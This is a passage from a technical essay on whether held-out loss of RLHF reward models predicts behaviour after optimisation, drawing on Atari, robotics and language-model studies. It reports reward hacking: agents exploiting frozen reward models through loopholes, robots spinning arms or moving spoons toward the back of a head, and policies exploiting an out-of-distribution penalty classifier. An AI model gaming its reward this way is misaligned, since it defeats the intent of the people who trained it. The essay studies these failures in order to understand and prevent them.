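Real reward models also disagree when they have learned from the same comparisons. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained ten on one data set and found that their scores differed by more than a harmless constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on pairs like those in training, and found that they diverged on other data. Two models built on separately pretrained language models chose different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. The experiment doesn't show how large the errors were, because some of those winners may have been equally good and equal accuracy does not imply an equal gap. It does show that a good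 average score on familiar pairs leaves much about how a model scores other data undetermined.

### Features that move together

Position and distance from the target are the same thing between 0 and 1, so no comparison there can reveal which one matters. The same problem arises whenever two features always change together in the data. Suppose every answer has an accuracy score x and a length score y, the true reward is 2x, and y equals x in every sampled answer. All four rewards in this table then have a gap of zero:

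| Reward | Sampled answer (x = 1, y = 1) | Long, inaccurate answer (x = 0, y = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 0 |
| 2y | 2 | 6 |
| x + y | 2 | 3 |
| 5x − 3y | 2 | −9 |

In practice, features are rarely identical, but a strong correlation is almost as bad. Suppose the length difference between the two answers in a pair deviates from their accuracy difference by a root mean square of 0.1. The margins of the learned reward x + y are then wrong by about 0.1. The KL divergence on a pair is at most one eighth of the squared margin error, so the gap is at most 0.00125 nats, and detecting it would take at least 12,600 sampled labels. Yet this reward gives the long, inaccurate answer a 0.73 probability of beating the sampled one, while the oracle gives it 0.12.

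### Groups that nobody compares

Suppose annotators compare formal answers only with other formal answers, and casual answers only with other casual ones. Adding 10 to the reward of every formal answer changes none of the margins in the data. If best-of-n selection chooses from a mixture of both styles, the winner depends mainly on this offset, which the labels did not influence.

Most chatbot data sets leave offsets of this kind free, because each pair contains two answers to the same prompt. These offsets do no harm as long as the reward is only used to choose among answers to one prompt. They become a problem if, for example, engineers use the reward to find the worst answers across all prompts.

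We can draw a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that if each item has its own separate reward and this graph is connected, the comparisons determine all the rewards up to a common constant. This is because a chain of comparisons links any two items, and the margins along the chain add up to the margin between them.

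Training a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. Direct preference optimisation, a common method of this type, has the lowest loss when the chatbot never gives b. But the loss is the same however the chatbot divides the remaining probability between a and c, provided a gets some of it, so the chatbot could give c, the worst answer, half the time and still have the lowest possible loss.

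### Pairs too rare to affect the average

A region can also be part of the sampled distribution and still have almost no influence on the gap. In the example with positions on a line, the KL divergence for the comparison between 0 and −1 is

(0.9933 − 0.0067) × 5 = 4.93 nats,

which is enormous for a single pair. But if only one held-out pair in 10,000 is of this kind and the rest lie between 0 and 1, the gap is only 0.0005 nats. A test set of 10,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no such pair at all, and it takes about 30,000 pairs to be 95% sure of including one. Even if exactly one turns up among 10,000, the estimated gap is 0.0005 with a standard error of 0.0005, so the average alone would not arouse suspicion.

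Rare pairs also supply few labels for training. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can ruin the choice of the best action, however many comparisons there are in total. Their example has four actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of three known features with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
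| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2, and one is between actions 2 and 3. Action 2 has a 27% chance of winning that last comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, which makes action 1 look better than action 4, the true best. Picking the action with the highest learned reward then loses at least one unit of true reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

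The error would barely change the gap on a test set with the same mixture of pairs. Under the paper's limit on the size of the weights, the learned reward's KL divergence on the pair of actions 2 and 3 is about 0.64 nats. With n = 10,000, this adds 0.00006 to the gap.

The example is extreme because the number of comparisons between actions 2 and 3 stays at one as n grows. If these comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, however small, more data would eventually correct the weight.

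### Why optimisation leaves the sampled region

Outside the sampled region, a learned reward may be too high for some answers and too low for others. Optimisation favours answers with high learned rewards, so it tends to select the ones whose rewards are too high.

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward equals the true reward for 990 of them. The other ten are of a kind missing from the training comparisons, and their learned rewards contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The answer with the highest learned reward is one of those ten about 95% of the time, and when it is, its true reward averages about 0.3. The best of the other 990 has an average true reward of 3.2. A test set from the same source as the training comparisons would contain no answers like those ten, so the measured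 gap would be zero.

Choosing an answer at random would do much less damage, because it would pick one of the ten only 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning also changes which answers are generated. If an unfamiliar kind of answer has an inflated reward, the policy learns to generate more such answers, and the old comparisons become less representative of its output. Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, to this combination of a shifting distribution and uncertain rewards.

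### A bound from the density ratio

If every pair that matters has some chance of being in the test set, the measured gap does limit the gap elsewhere. Let ν(pair) be the probability of a pair under the new distribution, for example the distribution after optimisation. Then

new gap = Σ ν × KL = Σ μ × (ν/μ) × KL ≤ max(ν/μ) × measured gap.

The ratio ν/μ is how many times more common the pair is in the new distribution than in the old one. With a measured gap of 0.001 nats and a largest ratio of 1,000, the new gap can be as high as 1 nat. This bound is not useful, since even a model that always predicts 50% has a gap of at most 0.693 nats. To guarantee that the learned reward loses no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new pairs, the new gap must be at most 0.005 nats, which at this ratio requires a measured gap of at most 0.000005. If the new distribution contains pairs that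 the old one cannot produce, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

The bound is exact when all the errors are on the pairs whose share grows the most. In the example with positions on a line, suppose the new distribution contains only comparisons between 0 and −1, which made up one in 10,000 of the old pairs. The ratio is 10,000, and multiplying it by the measured gap of 0.00049 nats gives the true new gap of 4.9 nats. When the errors are spread evenly over all pairs, the gap hardly changes and the bound is far too high.

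Best-of-n selection bounds the density ratio if the candidates come from the same policy as the test answers. The winner's quantile u in the learned ranking has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n. If the measured gap is 0.001, the gap for comparisons between a best-of-16 winner and an ordinary answer is therefore at most 0.016. For comparisons between two such winners, the ratio can reach 16², so the gap is at most 0.256.

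Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. A chatbot writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes almost 14,000 times as likely (1.1¹⁰⁰).

### Coverage coefficients

The density ratio treats every pair as if its margin could be wrong independently of all the others. In reality, a reward function that fits the sampled pairs may be unable to go very wrong on some of the new ones. Recent theory therefore compares errors instead of densities. Liu, Lu and colleagues use a coverage coefficient that is essentially

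C = max over possible rewards of (average margin error on new pairs) / (root-mean-square margin error on sampled pairs).

Each new pair has one answer from the policy of interest and one from a baseline policy. C is at most the largest density ratio, and it can be much smaller if the set of possible rewards is restricted.

They prove that their training method produces a policy whose true reward falls short of that of the policy of interest by at most an amount that grows with C² + 1 and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. When C is large, doubling it requires about 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The guarantee depends on a penalty in their method that counteracts inflated rewards, so it doesn't apply to a policy that only maximises the learned reward.

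*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that a cautious method, which marks down uncertain rewards, needs data covering only the policy it has to match, while a greedy policy needs data covering every policy it might end up following. The greedy policy picks the answer with the highest learned reward, so an inflated reward anywhere can lead it to the wrong answer.

Better algorithms can't always make up for poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites two earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner needs roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient of the best policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee that requires a number of comparisons proportional to the paper's own coverage coefficient, and the earlier proofs suggest that this requirement is not just a weakness of its proof.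 A typical problem may need far fewer samples than the worst case.

### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity, written λ, to measure how well the comparisons link the items. The version in their follow-up paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), is based on the mean squared difference between the margins of two reward functions. λ is the smallest possible ratio of this difference on the sampled pairs to the same difference on the pairs that matter, for any two reward functions in the set under consideration. It is 1 if the two kinds of pairs have the same distribution, and 0 if two rewards can agree on all the sampled pairs but not on the pairs that matter.

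For example, suppose half of all answers are formal and half are casual, and only one in 1,000 sampled pairs contains one of each, compared with half of the pairs that matter. If the offset between the two groups is wrong by c, the mean squared margin error is 0.001c² on the sampled pairs and 0.5c² on the pairs that matter. The connectivity is at most the ratio of these errors, 0.002, even though the comparison graph is connected.

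In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the sampling process chose high-scoring and low-scoring items as the rejected one. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They explain that connectivity describes the worst case. When it is low, some reward functions are hard to learn, but the true reward may not be one of them.

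They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets. In each case they froze a language model with 8 billion parameters and fitted only a linear layer on top of it. They tested all four on pairs from one of the data sets, UltraFeedback, labelled by a separate reward model, and computed a variant of connectivity:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
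|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two data sets with low connectivity contain mostly safety comparisons, and both did worse than SHP despite their larger margins. Four data sets are not much evidence, though, and PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy. The training labels may also have differed in how closely they matched the standards of the model that labelled the test pairs.

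The follow-up paper shows that a common way of collecting data can reduce connectivity. Many engineers build training pairs by generating N answers and pairing the best with one of the rest. A larger N widens the margins that the reward model learns, which makes the order of a pair easier to get right. But nearly every comparison then involves one of the very best answers, so mediocre answers are rarely compared with each other. On synthetic data, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real chatbot answers, a small N eventually matched a large N but did not beat it, perhaps because the test pairs depended less on comparisons between mediocre answers.

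### When a small gap does carry over

Reward models often work on unfamiliar data, even though a small gap alone doesn't guarantee it. The model trained on HH-RLHF ordered 74% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, although its training data included none of them. This is possible because a reward model can represent some functions more easily than others. If the true reward belongs to a suitably restricted set, a small gap does constrain the reward outside the sampled region.

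To see how, we first convert the gap into a margin error. As a function of the model's margin, the KL divergence has its minimum at the oracle's margin, and its curvature is q(1 − q), where q is the model's probability. If no margin is larger than 2 in either direction, the curvature is at least 0.105. The mean squared margin error on the sampled pairs is then at most 2 × gap / 0.105, and dividing by the connectivity gives

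mean squared margin error on new pairs ≤ 19 × gap / λ.

With a gap of 0.001 and a connectivity of 0.5, the root-mean-square error of the margins on the new pairs is at most 0.20. If the gap stays the same but the connectivity is 0.002, as in the example of formal and casual answers, the limit is 3.1, which is useless for margins no larger than 2.

For linear rewards, which are weighted sums of known features, connectivity depends on how much the feature differences vary in each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square margin error on the sampled pairs shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) as the number of comparisons n grows, where d is the number of features. If the features vary in every direction, this also limits the error in the weights:

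error in weights ≤ (root-mean-square margin error) / √λ_min.

Here λ_min is the mean squared feature difference in the direction where the features vary least. A gap of 0.001 allows a margin error of 0.14. If λ_min is 1, the weights are also wrong by at most 0.14 in total. In the earlier example where length nearly equals accuracy, λ_min is about 0.005, and the weights could be wrong by almost 2. Even with well-spread features, the possible margin error on a new pair grows in proportion to its feature difference, so a pair ten times as far apart can have ten times the error.

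An experimenter can calculate λ_min from the pairs without their labels. Knowing whether the true reward is linear in those features is harder, and the example with positions on a line shows why a gap of zero isn't enough to establish it. If we assume that the reward has the form ax, comparisons between 0 and 1 determine that a is −5. This leaves only one possible reward, −5x, which has a gap of zero but is wrong at every negative position because the true reward, −5|x|, doesn't have the assumed form. If we instead allow rewards of the form ax + b|x|, which include the true one, the same comparisons determine only that a + b = −5. Enough comparisons with positions between −0.1 and 0 would determine a and b separately, and therefore the reward at −1 or even −10.

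To rely on a small gap outside the sampled region, we must assume that the true reward has the assumed form and the features keep their meaning everywhere the learned reward will be used. To predict people's choices as well as the reward, we must also assume that the rule that turns margins into choices stays the same there.

These assumptions are most plausible for rewards that engineers write as sums of a few physical quantities, such as a robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, and hardest to defend for a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended guarantee has an error term that depends on how curved the reward function is and does not disappear with more data. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove this term.

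## Experiments that compare held-out scores with behaviour after optimisation

The assumptions that would let a small gap carry over to behaviour after optimisation are hard to check for a neural network, but researchers can optimise a learned reward and observe the resulting behaviour. A full test would train many reward models on labels from a known oracle, measure each model's gap on held-out pairs, train a policy on each learned reward, and score the policy's behaviour with the true reward. Few studies do all of this, and most report accuracy instead of loss. Gao and colleagues come closest to using the gap, because their labels are deterministic and the oracle's log loss is therefore zero, but they relate the gap only to best-of-n selection.

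### Atari agents and a floor set by ties

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, from 2018, reports a loss, a floor and the scores of the trained agents. The loss is the training loss, not a held-out one, and the floor comes only from ties. The paper also compares the scores of agents trained on the learned reward with those of agents that the same algorithm trained on the true game reward:

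| Game | Training loss | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward | Share of true-reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | close to the floor | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% |
| Breakout | close to the floor | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | close to the floor | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% |
| Private Eye | close to the floor | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% |
| Hero | 50–100% above | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% |
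| Q\*bert | 50–100% above | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% |
| Seaquest | 50–100% above | 500 | 12,400 | 4% |
| Enduro | over four times the floor | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% |

The ratio of loss to floor predicts these scores poorly. Enduro has by far the highest ratio, yet its agent reached 62% of the true-reward score, about the same share as in Montezuma's Revenge and more than twice the share in Breakout.

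The scores also depend on more than the quality of the reward model. Agents trained on the true reward received it at every step, whereas the preference labels covered less than 1% of the other agents' experience. In Breakout, automatic labels that favoured human demonstrations hurt performance, because the human player never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface its submarine. Staying underwater gave it more time to shoot enemies, which outweighed the small penalty for ending a game, and the labels didn't convey how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies.

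The experimenters also took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the original agent, which had trained alongside the reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes and the learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply. The loss had stayed close to the floor in two of these three games.

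Closeness to the floor is weak evidence in those two games because so many of their pairs are ties. If 90% of pairs are ties, the floor is 0.624 nats. A reward model that has learned nothing and gives every clip the same reward has a loss of 0.693, only 11% above the floor. Dividing the gap by the share of untied pairs gives a more informative figure, which for this model is 0.693 however many ties there are.

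A small gap on the untied pairs wouldn't have ruled out the loopholes either. Each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, so a reward model can get the clip's total right while assigning reward to the wrong moments. The learned and true rewards agreed more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. According to the paper, this imprecise timing made some games exploitable. For example, an agent might keep repeating the moment just before a reward without ever collecting it.

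The experimenters found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. In the normal runs, the oracle kept labelling clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so once an exploit became common, it appeared in the training pairs and the reward model could learn to give it low reward. Performance still dropped temporarily in some of these runs while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

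### Accurate rewards and failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of failure systematically on simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

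For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded 324 runs, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs of these runs for training. The test set had 1,770 pairs made from 60 other runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

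| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy can also fail because its own training went wrong. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The worse policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so the fault lay in the learned reward.

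The opposite happened in Half Cheetah, a simulated running task. With the largest data set, the learned reward had a validation accuracy of 99.7%. The policy trained on it succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward far higher, 816 to 191, so the failure came from policy training. The true reward in Half Cheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, and this leaves little room for misleading correlations.

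The failure in Feeding is a real case of the earlier example with positions on a line. In most recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the difference between their positions along one axis nearly always had the same sign. The learned reward used this signed difference instead of the distance. It correctly ranked a successful feeding above spilled food, but it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, when a correct reward would have started to fall. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

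In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The arm's speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight barely mattered at the speeds in the training data, but at the extreme speeds the policy reached, it contributed more reward than touching the target.

These experiments measured accuracy, not the gap. Tien and colleagues computed the log loss on validation pairs, but used it only to decide when to stop training. The test accuracies still imply a minimum gap, because the oracle was deterministic and each reversed pair has a loss of at least ln 2. This minimum is 0.024 nats in Reacher, 0.017 in Feeding and 0.050 in Itch Scratching. The main results therefore show that high accuracy can accompany a badly wrong reward, but they don't show what happens when the gap is close to zero.

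Within a single task, better accuracy often went with better behaviour. In Feeding, increasing the number of training pairs from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326 raised the test accuracy from 89.1% to 96.0% and then 97.6%, and the success rate from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%. In Reacher, however, the last increase in training data raised accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, while the average true reward of the resulting policy fell from −11.9 to −42.7. Across all their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that validation error was not strongly correlated with performance.

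Changing the reward model's inputs could affect the policy much more than the held-out score. In Reacher, the inputs included joint angles and speeds, which have no direct effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy but raised validation and test accuracy only slightly. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the position difference, which the reward model needed.

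The reverse problem occurs when the reward model lacks a necessary input. In another Feeding experiment, the reward model could not observe the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food either, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward.

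Noisy labels made policies worse but did not always lower the reward model's accuracy. In one set of experiments, a simulated labeller that sampled its answers from the logistic formula mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. In the paper's main comparison of noise types, a reward model trained on such labels had a test accuracy at least as high as one trained on perfect labels, but the policy optimised against it did far worse. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

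Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. They trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the training runs and penalised the policy for such behaviour, but the policy exploited the classifier too and did even worse. They then added fresh labels in 50 rounds, each with ten new runs from the latest policy. The test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. This differs from the Atari result, perhaps because the methods and tasks differed in many ways. Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary, but it does show that labelling new behaviour doesn't always solve the problem.

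They chose their main tasks because the failure occurs in them, so we can't infer from the results how common it is. Both this study and the Atari one used small networks trained from scratch. Later studies mostly concern chatbot reward models, which start from large pretrained language models and may learn different regularities from the same number of labels.

### Validation loss and best-of-n results

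The most direct evidence in favour of the gap comes from Gao and colleagues, who hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data. They trained reward models with many combinations of network size and amount of data, used each one to select the best of 1,000 answers, and scored the selected answers with the gold reward model. They plotted these gold scores against validation loss and concluded that the results provide "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

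Some of the relationship between held-out loss and gold reward comes from reward models that had learned almost nothing. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss close to that of a coin flip, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Above that threshold, all sizes improved with more data. A measure can distinguish useless reward models from useful ones without reliably ranking the useful ones.

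The experiment's design also favoured the gap as a predictor of behaviour after optimisation. The validation pairs and the 1,000 candidates came from the same kind of policy, so the optimiser could only reach rarer answers from the region that validation already covered. All the reward models shared the gold model's architecture. However, with deterministic labels the loss also depends on the scale of the rewards, so rescaling them before comparing the losses might have strengthened the relationship.

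A single value of n also captures only one point on a curve. Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from the original one by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-n selection the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, so d is 2.43. They found that the gold reward, measured relative to the original policy, follows

R = d × (α − βd).

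The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β).

Suppose one reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and another has α = 0.8 and β = 0.118. Selecting the best of n = 1,000 candidates with either model gives a gold reward of 1.25. At n = 60,000, the largest number of candidates in the paper, the gold reward falls to 1.16 with the first model and rises to 1.35 with the second. Two reward models can therefore give equal results at n = 1,000 without being equally robust.

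For reinforcement learning, a different curve fits,

R = d × (α − β ln d).

With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, and β shrank as the models grew. This would make it easier to describe robustness with a single number such as validation loss, but Gao and colleagues compared loss with gold reward only for best-of-n selection. In the reinforcement learning runs, they varied the amount of data at only one size of reward model. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but this doesn't show that models of different sizes with the same loss would behave alike.

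In a small simulation by Melo and colleagues, the win rate of best-of-n selection rose with held-out log-likelihood. This result has the same limitation, because the simulation also selected from familiar answers and involved no reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy and regret in language models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared both kinds of optimisation, but they measured accuracy rather than log loss. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same comparisons but flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold model and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations.

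They optimised a policy against each reward model by selecting the best of 1,280 answers and, separately, by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. To compare the results, they calculated

(gain from optimising the learned reward) / (gain from optimising the gold reward),

with both gains measured by the gold model. If optimising the gold reward directly raises the gold score by 2 points and optimising the learned reward raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75. A value of 1 means no regret, and a negative value means that optimisation made the answers worse.

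The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that higher accuracy always went with lower regret. Wen and colleagues stress that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regrets. The 90 combinations are also weaker evidence than 90 independent results would be, because they involve only ten reward models, all built on the same language model and trained on the same pairs.

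To check other sources of error, they trained more reward models, varying the size of the underlying language model in some and the amount of training data in others. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n selection noticeably less well when the training data differed than when the language model did. They also used publicly available reward models to select the best of 32 answers on a chat benchmark, and had GPT-4o grade the selected answers. Reward models with higher accuracy tended to get higher grades, but again models with similar accuracy got different grades.

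How well accuracy predicted regret also depended on the quality of the answers in the test pairs. It predicted regret best for best-of-n when the pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, and for PPO when they compared a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so its results depend more on how the reward model orders the best answers.

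Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Much of this improvement may come from having more pairs. But when the total number of answers was fixed, having more answers per prompt was still generally better than having more prompts.

Wen and colleagues tested expected calibration error but not log loss. Expected calibration error groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often its predictions were right. Its rank correlation with the outcome was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation for best-of-n is not surprising, because doubling every reward can greatly increase the calibration error without changing which answer is chosen.

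For the same reason, anyone using the gap to predict the outcome of best-of-n selection should rescale the rewards first. The correlation of 0.17 doesn't show how well the remaining gap would predict that outcome, because calibration error, unlike log loss, doesn't reflect how well a model separates good answers from bad ones.

### When accuracy alone would be enough

Wen and colleagues also worked out what the relationship between accuracy and overoptimisation would be if a learned reward were just the true reward plus random noise. Let both be independent and normally distributed across answers, with standard deviations σ_r for the true reward and σ for the noise. A randomly drawn pair is then in the right order with probability

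accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ/σ_r)/π.

Optimisation selects answers with a high learned reward, and part of that reward is lucky noise. If a selected answer has a learned reward of c above the average, its true reward is above the average by

c × σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

In this model, the two formulas together imply that the real share of the apparent gain depends only on accuracy and equals cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)). About 90% of the apparent gain is real at an accuracy of 90%, half at 75%, and about a third at 70%.

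The best-of-n experiments included outliers that didn't fit this relationship. With one reward model as the gold model, the gold score hardly fell under heavy optimisation. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned rewards, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

Random noise of this kind cannot explain a fall in true reward, because the share of the gain that is real stays the same however high c is, so the expected true reward keeps rising with the learned reward. Gao and colleagues, who derived the formula for the real gain, attribute most of the decline in their experiments to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, but beyond some point extra length no longer helps. Such errors are not independent of the reward, and they grow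 as optimisation proceeds.

### Reward models on a benchmark and in training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared a larger and more varied group of reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the only good answer among four, so random guessing gets 25% right. The benchmark again measures accuracy, and it has no oracle whose probabilities could provide a floor for log loss.

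One study compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-16 selection on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The correlation was 0.87. The study deliberately included reward models with a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation because it is easier to separate very weak models from very strong ones than to rank the strong ones.

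They then used 17 of the reward models for PPO. The starting policy had an average score of 54.1 on nine tests, and a model trained directly on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but a higher benchmark score made little difference between 49.8 and 68.5, where all the reward models brought the policy's average to about 60.

This plateau applied only when the reward model and the policy had similar origins. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores came from a different version of Llama than the policy. Policies trained on them did much worse, and changing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't fix this. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Best-of-16 results stayed correlated with the benchmark scores, so these reward models could evidently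 recognise good answers from the starting policy.

Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They observed an effect when the reward model and the policy started from related language models, but did not establish its cause. One possible explanation is that such a reward model judges the policy's later answers more reliably, but their experiments don't test this explanation against others.

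The reported results are for the best version of each policy saved during training, over several training settings. This suits engineers who can test a policy before releasing it, but it hides any later decline. The plateau at about 60 therefore shows that the reward models could all support a good policy, not that they were equally safe to optimise for longer. The results also measure performance on skill tests, which may differ from the preferences that the reward models had learned.

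### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy that generates the answers, and the distribution of the selected answers is only 1.8 nats from that policy at n = 16 and 6.2 nats at n = 1,280. Pairs of answers from the original policy are therefore relevant test data, even if they contain too few of the very best answers.

Gao and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence from the original policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The trained policy can therefore produce responses very different from those in the held-out pairs.

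KL divergence alone doesn't measure how much harm optimisation does. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced less optimisation and less overoptimisation than best-of-n. Some of the changes it makes to a policy, such as a different choice of words, have nothing to do with the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same learned reward, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in learned reward to achieve the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward. Its results are therefore harder to predict from the original answers, but not necessarily worse.

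Best-of-n also differs from PPO in that it treats every prompt separately. A reward model that is bad at judging mathematics picks poor mathematical answers, but this doesn't affect its choices for programming questions. PPO changes a single network that answers all the prompts, so training on one kind can affect the others. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the mathematics results of best-of-n, but only 0.15 with those of PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts was a better predictor of PPO's mathematics results, with a correlation of 0.31.

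PPO also depends on the size of the reward differences, whereas best-of-n uses only the order. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that the results of reinforcement learning depend on both a reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary between a policy's answers to the same prompt. Small differences give the policy little to learn from, even if the answers are all ranked correctly. Policy training can also fail when the learned reward is good, as happened in Half Cheetah.

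Wen and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence to test whether keeping the policy closer to the original makes the outcome of PPO easier to predict. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the outcome rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. A still larger penalty sometimes made training collapse. Although the penalty improved the overall ranking, it made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy.

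Results can be more predictable without being better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the original but did not increase the gold reward at a given distance.

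## Further checks to run beside the gap

An experimenter with a simulated oracle can look for errors that don't show up in the average gap. The main options, from least to most demanding, are to break the gap down by kind of pair, retest the reward model on optimised outputs, compare its reward function directly with the true one, and train a policy on the reward model.

### Errors by strength and by region

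We can break the gap down by preference strength without new labels. We group the test pairs by the oracle's probability for the better item, then compute each group's average KL divergence and the share of its pairs that the learned reward misorders. The overall gap is the average of the group gaps, weighted by group size. A deterministic oracle gives every better item a probability of 1, so we have to group its pairs by true margin instead.

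An overall gap of 0.010 could come from a gap of 0.010 in every group, or from 0.001 on 95% of the pairs and 0.181 on the other 5%. If those 5% are the strongest preferences, the reward model is much less useful than you would expect from the average.

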